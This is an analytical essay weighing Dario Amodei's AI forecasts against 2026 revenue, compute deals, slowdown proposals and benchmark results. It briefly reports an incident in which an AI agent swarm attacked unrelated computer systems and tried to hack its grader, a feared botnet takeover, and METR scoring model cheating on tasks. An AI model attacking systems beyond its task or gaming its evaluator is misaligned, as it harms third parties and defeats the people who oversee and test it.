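Amodei was unsure whether the technology could handle tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery as fundamental as CRISPR, the gene-editing method. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score results, and a plan for Mars, for example, can't be scored until the crew has landed.

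Amodei answered that training on checkable tasks also makes models better at tasks that can't be checked, and that Anthropic was already seeing this. If he was wrong, he expected a partial failure, in which AI mastered everything checkable and some of the rest. Patel took the emphasis on checking as a hint that Amodei didn't really believe the models generalised, since people learn both kinds of work. Amodei replied that the generalisation was why he was "almost sure".

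Five percent seems low for this doubt. By his definition, powerful AI has to write extremely good novels and be smarter than Nobel Prize winners, who mostly win for the kind of discovery he was unsure about. The unverifiable tasks are a large part of the difference between a country of geniuses and a country of very good programmers. But his odds were for ten years, and he didn't say how much of the 50% chance of missing the earlier date came from the same doubt.

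The doubt may also affect software engineering, where Amodei was most confident. Patel pointed out that engineers have to do things that can't be checked, like writing memos about a grand vision. Amodei said that was the company's job, not the engineer's. Later, Patel asked whether doing the job end to end included setting technical direction and understanding the context of the problem, and Amodei said, "Yes. I mean all of that." Patel remarked that this amounted to AGI. If the job includes all of that, it nearly does, and the "one or two years" Amodei gave for software engineering is much bolder than it sounds.

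### Two exponentials

Patel asked why the world hadn't changed more if AI was so capable. Amodei described two fast exponentials, one for what models can do and another that follows it for how widely people use them. He thought adoption was faster than for any earlier technology but "not infinitely fast".

His main evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. He used Claude Code as an example of what slows adoption. A programmer can start using it in minutes, but at a large company the lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and managers have to understand why they should spend $50 million on it before they roll it out to 3,000 developers. He said a start-up would adopt it many months before a big food company.

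Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He thought an AI worker should be easier to hire than a human because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes, every copy can share what one copy has learned, and an employer who has tested one copy knows what the next will be like. Employers put up with the trouble of hiring people, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year, because people are useful.

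Both arguments have some merit. Security reviews take months however good the product is, and a better model doesn't speed up legal review. But diffusion can only explain the slow use of an ability that already exists. Amodei accepted this, saying he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI" and that if a country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it". This makes his forecast roughly testable, because by his own account he can't claim in 2028 that the geniuses arrived on time but went unnoticed.

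In the essay, Amodei also used this lag to explain why powerful AI might be one to two years away while the loss of half of entry-level office jobs could take up to five. He didn't expect the delay to protect workers for long, because he thought start-ups would either help established companies adopt AI faster or take their customers.

He then combined the two exponentials into a revenue forecast, saying it was hard to see how there wouldn't be "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030". In the slowest case he considered plausible, the geniuses arrive in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. He didn't say whether he meant one company's revenue or the whole industry's, but the industry's is the more natural reading. A footnote in the essay shows how a single company could get there. Employers pay about $60 trillion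 a year for labor worldwide, so a company that did a quarter of that work at a fifth of the price would earn $3 trillion. The arithmetic is correct, but it is an enormous assumption that one company would do a quarter of the world's work.

### Why Anthropic didn't buy a trillion dollars of computing power

Patel asked why Anthropic was being so careful about buying computing power if Amodei believed all this. He argued that a data center full of Nobel Prize winners would be worth trillions, and that a company expecting one within two years should want the biggest it could get.

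Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon the revenue would follow. It might take one or two years, or possibly five. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so early in 2026 he had to decide how much computing power to have at the end of 2027. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $10 billion a year. If it kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. He could order enough computing power to match, but the contracts run for about five years, so he would be committing to $5 trillion.

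| Growth in revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Short of a $1 trillion annual bill by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | Nothing |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $900 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $750 billion |

He said the company would go bankrupt even with $800 billion in revenue. If growth came a year late or was only fivefold, he said, "then you go bankrupt". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) used that line in its headline. The calculation is simplified because it leaves out salaries and any income from renting out spare chips, though competitors might be trying to rent out theirs too. Still, investors could not come close to covering a $750 billion shortfall, so these omissions hardly affect the conclusion.

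Patel objected that if pharmaceutical companies were slow to hire the geniuses, Anthropic could put them to work on AI research or have them start companies. Amodei replied that spending more on research brings diminishing returns. In a simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, half of it on research. Raising the research share to 70% multiplies the research budget by only 1.4, which buys a slightly better model. He also said that the $10 trillion of computing power Patel had in mind for 2027 wasn't available to buy. When Patel replied that Amodei should at least want that much by 2029, Amodei said the industry's planned growth came to "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". By his own figures, that is right for 2029, but the 2028 total is only $1–1.5 trillion.

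Amodei's decision to decline the trillion-dollar order is compatible with the odds he gave. For revenue to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, the geniuses would have to arrive early in his window and customers would have to start paying for them almost immediately. If he gave the first a 25% chance and the second 20%, the chance of both is 5%, which is too low to stake a company on. Even someone certain of the technology might refuse, but so would someone who thought powerful AI was ten years away. Patel made this point, saying that Amodei's worldview seemed compatible with trillions of dollars of value being a decade off, and Amodei answered only, "That's just not my view." Declining the order shows that he wasn't nearly certain of fast revenue, but it is very little evidence of whether his 50% was sincere.

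Events since then have partly gone against him. In May he told a developers' conference that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. VentureBeat reports that he blamed this for the company's shortage of computing power. That rate means roughly tripling in a quarter, and revenue was indeed running at about $30 billion a year. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that Amodei had "screwed the pooch compared to OpenAI", which had signed much bigger deals. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic ended up buying $5 billion of short-term computing power, which turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

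So far, though, he looks right about the trillion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026) and $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It grew between 11 and 12% a month, which would bring it to almost exactly $100 billion at the end of December, the first step of his tenfold scenario. Another year at the same pace would multiply it by less than four, to about $370 billion at the end of 2027, and an annual bill of $1 trillion would have ruined the company.

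Anthropic's purchases are better evidence of its expectations than the purchases it turned down. By the autumn it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. The payments run to 2045, so the total is less like the order Amodei refused to place than it sounds. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year between those dates. Some of the spending is also avoidable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is subject to conditions or termination rights.

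An average of $117 billion a year is more than Anthropic now takes in, so the company is betting on much more growth, but not on a market worth trillions. A company with a quarter of a $2 trillion market would take in $500 billion a year and would want far more computing power than $117 billion a year buys. But data centers take only a year or two to arrange, so Amodei can wait until 2027 or 2028 to order what he thinks he will need in 2029.

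## What he has said since New Delhi, March to December 2026

In his main public statements between March and early December 2026, Amodei said AI was moving faster and faster, but he stopped saying how many years away powerful AI was. The only new date people attributed to him, 2028, came from his company.

### Where 2028 came from

In May, an AI-generated gentic.news article, *Dario Amodei Predicts AGI by 2028, Cites 'Mythos' Step Change*, attributed that prediction to him on the basis of a post on X. The original source is a paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), which Anthropic published on 14 May. It sketches two scenarios for 2028, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". The paper refers to Amodei as "our CEO", so these are not his own words. The article also wrongly describes Mythos Preview as the codename of a future model, although Anthropic had released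 it to selected partners in April, and calls the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* a book.

Anthropic used "transformative AI" to mean the level of intelligence of a country of geniuses, which it thought "may be close at hand". Amodei presumably agreed, but "to have arrived" sets only a latest date, so AI that appeared in March 2027 would satisfy it. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter about Chinese AI, compared the paper with Amodei's January 2025 post, which gave 2026–2027, and asked why the date had moved to 2028. The two don't contradict each other, since an arrival in 2027 would make both true. But in March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027, and the new wording allows at least most of another year, which makes the question harder to answer.

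Amodei had already given Patel roughly even odds for early 2028, so the paper tells us little new about his own view.

### Urgency without a date

Amodei's June essay called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. He wrote that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation moves slowly, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He also wrote that, after the cyber risks of Mythos Preview, biological risks "may soon follow" and serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". He gave no date for either. In 2023 he had warned the Senate about the risk of biological attacks within a period that ended a month after the June essay, and the essay still described that danger as in the future.

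In September he told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he "agrees more than he disagrees" with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026). He did not mention timing in that remark.

He gave CBS an interview the same weekend. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* reports that he called that growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". In New Delhi, exponential growth had been his reason for expecting powerful AI soon. CBS also titled a clip *Anthropic CEO says he didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress*. In February he had told Patel that progress was about on schedule, so if the title is accurate, he had changed his mind. But the title is an editor's paraphrase, and he may have been talking about something he underestimated years ago.

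In its October share filing, Anthropic disclosed information about code, computing contracts and human oversight, but gave no definite date for powerful AI. A Fortune headline about the filing presented the "country of geniuses" as something Amodei wants.

After the company's shares began trading in November, he said it would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*. He repeated that powerful AI could compress a century of medical progress into a decade, and said "all we have are early results" so far. A week later, he rejected handing governance decisions to AI, according to Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* (2026). He did not say in either statement when powerful AI would arrive.

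Amodei came closest to updating his New Delhi forecast on 30 November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" (Amodei, 2026). In February he had said this was a small number of years away, and now he described it in the present tense. But he dropped "most humans" and "most things", and AI can surpass people in one domain after another long before it has surpassed them in most domains.

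### The September post

On the weekend of 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted each company to take enough time to make its models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that it had. He did not ask companies to stop training, and he expected that progress would "still seem fast".

The first of his two reasons was that "since roughly this summer" AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He had described this feedback loop at Davos. He thought that if it were left unchecked, AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control the systems.

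The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

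His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they look at how it trains models as well as at the finished product. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this is legally difficult for competitors to do, so they would need the government's support.
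3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't asked for this earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world, and he compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways worth studying. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

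### How near he seems to think it is

Amodei made this argument without naming a year for powerful AI, but he left some clues.

His statement about the botnet is the most specific. Six to 12 months from September 2026 is March to September 2027, which overlaps the early part of the window he gave Patel. However, a swarm like that needs two of the properties of powerful AI, many copies and the ability to work alone for a long time, but it doesn't have to write a good novel or match a Nobel Prize winner in biology. He also described it as a worry about something that "could" happen.

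Another clue is his remark that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036. In 2024 he had allowed five to ten years for progress on that scale, counted from the arrival of powerful AI. Cures by 2031 would therefore require powerful AI to exist already, while cures by 2036 would let it arrive as late as 2031 if the work then took only five years. This is weak evidence, because he may have reused a familiar phrase without recalculating the dates.

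The claim about the summer matters more because his shorter dates in February depended on the speedup from AI growing quickly, and in September he was in effect saying that it had. Somebody who gave even odds for early 2028 and then saw progress become drastically faster ought to bring the date forward or raise the odds, unless he had already counted on the acceleration. Amodei didn't publicly do either. The omission is frustrating because readers can't judge whether an extra year is worth the trouble without knowing how many years there are to begin with.

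### What changed after January

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "untenable". If every company in the democracies slowed down, he argued, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he saw no way to convince them to stop or to enforce an agreement. He thought the United States and its allies could still achieve a "slight moderation" by denying their rivals chips, which would set those rivals back by a few years, and using some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

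By June, Anthropic had moved partway toward supporting a slowdown. Clark and Marina Favaro, who runs the company's research arm, wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI (Quartz, 2026), but they did not call for anyone to do either.

On 30 November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he still wanted export controls. But his view of slowing down had changed. In January he thought a lead over China might make that possible. By September he thought companies must do it, with inspectors to check on them. By November he also wanted a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people.

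The slowdown he has in mind also seems larger. If powerful AI is one to two years away, another year or two would roughly double the wait, which is hard to call slight. He could answer that progress sped up over the summer, so slowing down would only return it to last winter's pace. He hasn't said how much slower he wants progress to be, so either reading is possible.

He also hasn't really answered his own objection from January. Evaluators inside American companies can't see what Chinese companies are doing, and he offers only an attempt at coordination to address that. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project pressed him on this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that a deal with China is therefore probably necessary.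 He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was frustrated that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job.

The political scientist Dave Karpf doubted that Amodei should be setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have an effect only because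 the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to the first step taken alone, and Amodei's November proposal for legislation partly meets it.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

By early December, companies and governments had agreed to more checking, but not to a slower pace.

Altman and Elon Musk backed the September post within a day or so, "even as their companies press ahead" (Singh, 2026, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. None of these measures limits how fast the companies develop AI, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,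 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and in late November Amodei described some further voluntary measures as first steps. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate, but objected that OpenAI's suggested measure was easy to game. The two companies had not yet agreed on what to measure or where to set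 the limit.

### What a slowdown does to the score

Amodei's forecasts describe what happens if companies keep building AI about as fast as they can, and he acknowledged in 2023 that a deliberate slowdown could stop a forecast from coming true. If companies do slow down and powerful AI hasn't arrived by early 2028, he can reasonably say that his forecast wasn't tested.

The table shows how much this matters. It compares his 50% for roughly early 2028 with a sceptic's 10%, the top of the range Mowshowitz gave for the end of 2027. The figures for a moderate slowdown rest on a made-up assumption that it would cut both probabilities by two fifths.

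| | Amodei's chance of a miss | Sceptic's chance of a miss | A miss favours the sceptic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 50% | 90% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Moderate slowdown | 70% | 94% | 1.3 to 1 |
| A halt that rules out arrival | 100% | 100% | Nothing |

A miss would not be strong evidence against a forecast with even odds, and a slowdown would make that evidence weaker. Unlike most forecasters, Amodei has some control over whether the condition that would excuse a miss occurs. But he has safety reasons for wanting a slowdown, and nothing suggests that he is looking for an excuse.

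It would help to settle now which delays would justify moving the deadline. If all the leading companies delayed training by six months, it would be fair to move it from February to August 2028, though even that may be generous if the slowdown only cancels an acceleration that Amodei hadn't expected. A pause at Anthropic alone shouldn't count, because the forecast is about AI from any company and the others could carry on. Holding back a finished model shouldn't count either, because a country of geniuses inside a company has arrived, whether or not customers can use it.

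The excuse doesn't apply to Anthropic's window of late 2026 or early 2027, because that window began before anyone agreed to a limit on speed.

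## How AI in December 2026 measures up to the forecasts

Amodei's forecasts assumed that AI companies would not slow down, and so far none has. Today's best models probably beat the average person at most mental tasks, which is one reading of what he predicted in New Delhi. They don't yet beat the people who do those tasks for a living, and they have only some of the properties of powerful AI.

### Most humans at most things

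Leading models now rarely fail at questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

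So the best models are unreliable on about one in seven of these easy questions. The failure rate should be lower in ordinary use, because the exam's questions were chosen to be hard for models, but a person who misread one picture in seven would be too unreliable for many office jobs.

Unfamiliar situations seem to be less of a weakness. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore an environment it hasn't seen before and work out how to solve it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as saying that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

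Paid work is harder for AI agents. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, and gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

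Matching a professional is much harder than beating most humans. Most people could not complete a freelance project to a professional standard, so a model that completes two in five probably already outperforms them.

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether six models could do its own work. It gave them 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they expect of one another. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

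Epoch ran the test again in November with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

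A model can score 82% with no task up to standard because it can earn most of the marks on every task and still produce nothing a manager would accept. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so benchmark scores are a poor guide to this kind of work. The test is small, though, and Epoch's researchers are not typical humans.

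### Which things count

Judging whether AI is better at "most things" requires listing the things and deciding how much each one counts. Suppose a researcher divides mental work into types and gives type i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. Let s_i be 1 if AI does that type better than the typical person in a comparison group, and 0 otherwise. AI is better at most things if the sum of w_i × s_i is more than one half. Amodei didn't specify the types, the weights or the comparison group.

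With made-up weights, the same AI can pass or fail:

| Type of work | AI ahead? | Equal weights | Weighted by hours people spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering factual questions | Yes | 20% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 20% | 1% |
| Writing code | Yes | 20% | 4% |
| Long projects that need judgment | No | 20% | 50% |
| Work that depends on looking closely | No | 20% | 35% |
| **Share where AI is ahead** | | **60%** | **15%** |

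Results from real tests vary just as much. The best model scores 12% on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and 75.5% on a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Both cover finance and law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that choosing tasks by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI will earn its first trillion dollars in a few lucrative fields, so the benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. That makes sense for an investor, but many of Amodei's "most humans" work in fields like those. In a University of California, Berkeley study of more than 50 industries, models scored below 25%, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026), though that was in July, before the current models came out.

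The comparison group matters even more than the weights. The New Delhi forecast was already close to true when Amodei made it if AI is compared with everybody. The comparison with people who do the work for a living is more informative, and there AI still falls short. But its rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance projects in about thirteen months makes Amodei's timeline of "a small number of years" look reasonable, and possibly cautious.

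### Powerful AI

Weights matter less for powerful AI because Amodei listed six properties, and the sensible reading requires all of them.

| Property in the 2024 definition | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly met: met in mathematics, partly in programming, not shown in biology or fiction |
| Uses everything a remote worker can, better than the most capable people | Partly met |
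| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met |
| Operates tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Not shown |
| Runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met: the numbers are plausible, the speed is too low |
| Copies work separately or together | Met |

Mathematics is the clearest success. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) is barely overstating its fame. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann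 Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

AI systems produced other major mathematical results in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In September OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI-written proofs from both Anthropic and OpenAI of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

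The definition's example for programming is writing difficult codebases from scratch. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in a different programming language. Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer led most of that work with a team's support and estimated the AI bill at about $120,000.

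These are huge programs, but both projects were rewrites. In a rewrite, the AI can use the old program to see exactly what the new one should do and to check the result, which a team starting from scratch can't do.

There is less evidence in the other fields. Amodei said in November that AI had produced only early results in medicine, and no novel written by AI appears to be widely recognized as extremely good.

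Models can use a keyboard, a mouse and a browser, but not better than the most capable humans. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra still fails more than a quarter of the tasks. The mistakes with pictures in *Humanity's First Exam* also count against this property. The main tests of AI agents use software, documents and web pages, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could run an experiment with robots or laboratory equipment.

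The number of copies is less of an obstacle. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch estimated nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. That is an upper bound for the whole world and assumes models that need little computing power. If a leading model needed 100 times as much, the figure would fall to 20 million, which is still in the range Amodei described. Agents are further from the required speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts them at "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete, while the definition requires at least ten times.

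Copies can work together. About 10,000 agents found OpenAI's fluid-flow proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person working full time about 440 years.

### Weeks of work, or minutes

How long AI can work alone is the most disputed property. On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its older tests were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, so it added much longer ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

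This is almost exactly the fastest rate anyone proposed to Greenblatt a year earlier. If a working week is 40 hours, four working weeks is two doublings away, and at this rate AI would get there around the middle of 2027. Progress on task length has therefore been fast enough for the "1–2 years" in Amodei's essay.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour estimate could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

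How cheating is scored makes a bigger difference. In its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated 11.3 hours counting the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours counting it as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty barely rises as task length goes from two minutes to 30, then climbs steadily. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. This means METR's curve overstates early progress, but recent models made their gains on longer tasks, where difficulty does climb with length.

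The larger problem is that most of METR's tasks are self-contained software problems that a program can mark, and METR compares the AI with a skilled person who is new to the project. Results from inside companies look very different. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covered the research tasks that its staff hand to agents. The agents finished 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). So they succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person perhaps two or three hours, not 40.

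The gap widens if the work has to be more reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Comparing the same models on both measures cuts the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

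Naam's numbers probably understate AI's abilities. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and researchers may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. Naam also has no comparable figures from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. But Greenblatt had guessed that real work was only about twice as hard for AI as METR's tasks, and at OpenAI the factor looks more like 15.

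### AI research

Amodei's shorter timelines depend on AI speeding up its own development. Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work. Growth of at least 26-fold in six months can't continue for long, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%, but it is the kind of change his argument requires.

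Claude may also be good at deciding which experiments to run. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight open-ended AI research tasks for models and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran them, so programming skill couldn't explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which suggests they matched the best experts around the start of the summer.

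METR's results were less encouraging. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results and the efficiency finding can both be right, because measuring efficiency requires a result that researchers can score, while only an experienced colleague can say whether a new test is worth running. Amodei discussed AI's weakness on work that is hard to score with Patel in February, and gave it only about a 5% chance of holding AI back for ten years.

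The best outside estimate of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. In February, Amodei had estimated the speedup at 15–20%.

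If AI accounts for more than half of a doubling, it alone has raised the pace of progress by at least 50%. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times faster would raise it by only about 70%. In March, Anthropic's research staff put their own gain at about four times. Either METR's middle estimate is too high, or partly automated research helps more than Greenblatt thought. If the second is true, the feedback loop Amodei described at Davos is stronger than his critics expected.

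### Greenblatt's calendar

Anthropic didn't say what 2026 would look like if powerful AI were coming in early 2027, so Greenblatt wrote a timeline. He took *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and compressed it to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI finished training in March 2027. Anthropic never adopted this timeline, but smooth progress toward powerful AI by early 2027 would have to follow a similar one.

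| 2026 | What AI can do inside the company | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March | Most tasks that take an engineer a day | Roughly on time |
| June | Most tasks that take two weeks | Behind |
| September | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks | Far behind |
| December | All research engineering | No sign of it so far |

Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that, by March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours half the time, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Dividing by Greenblatt's factor of two gives about six hours of real engineering, slightly less than a working day. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that guess much too conservative.

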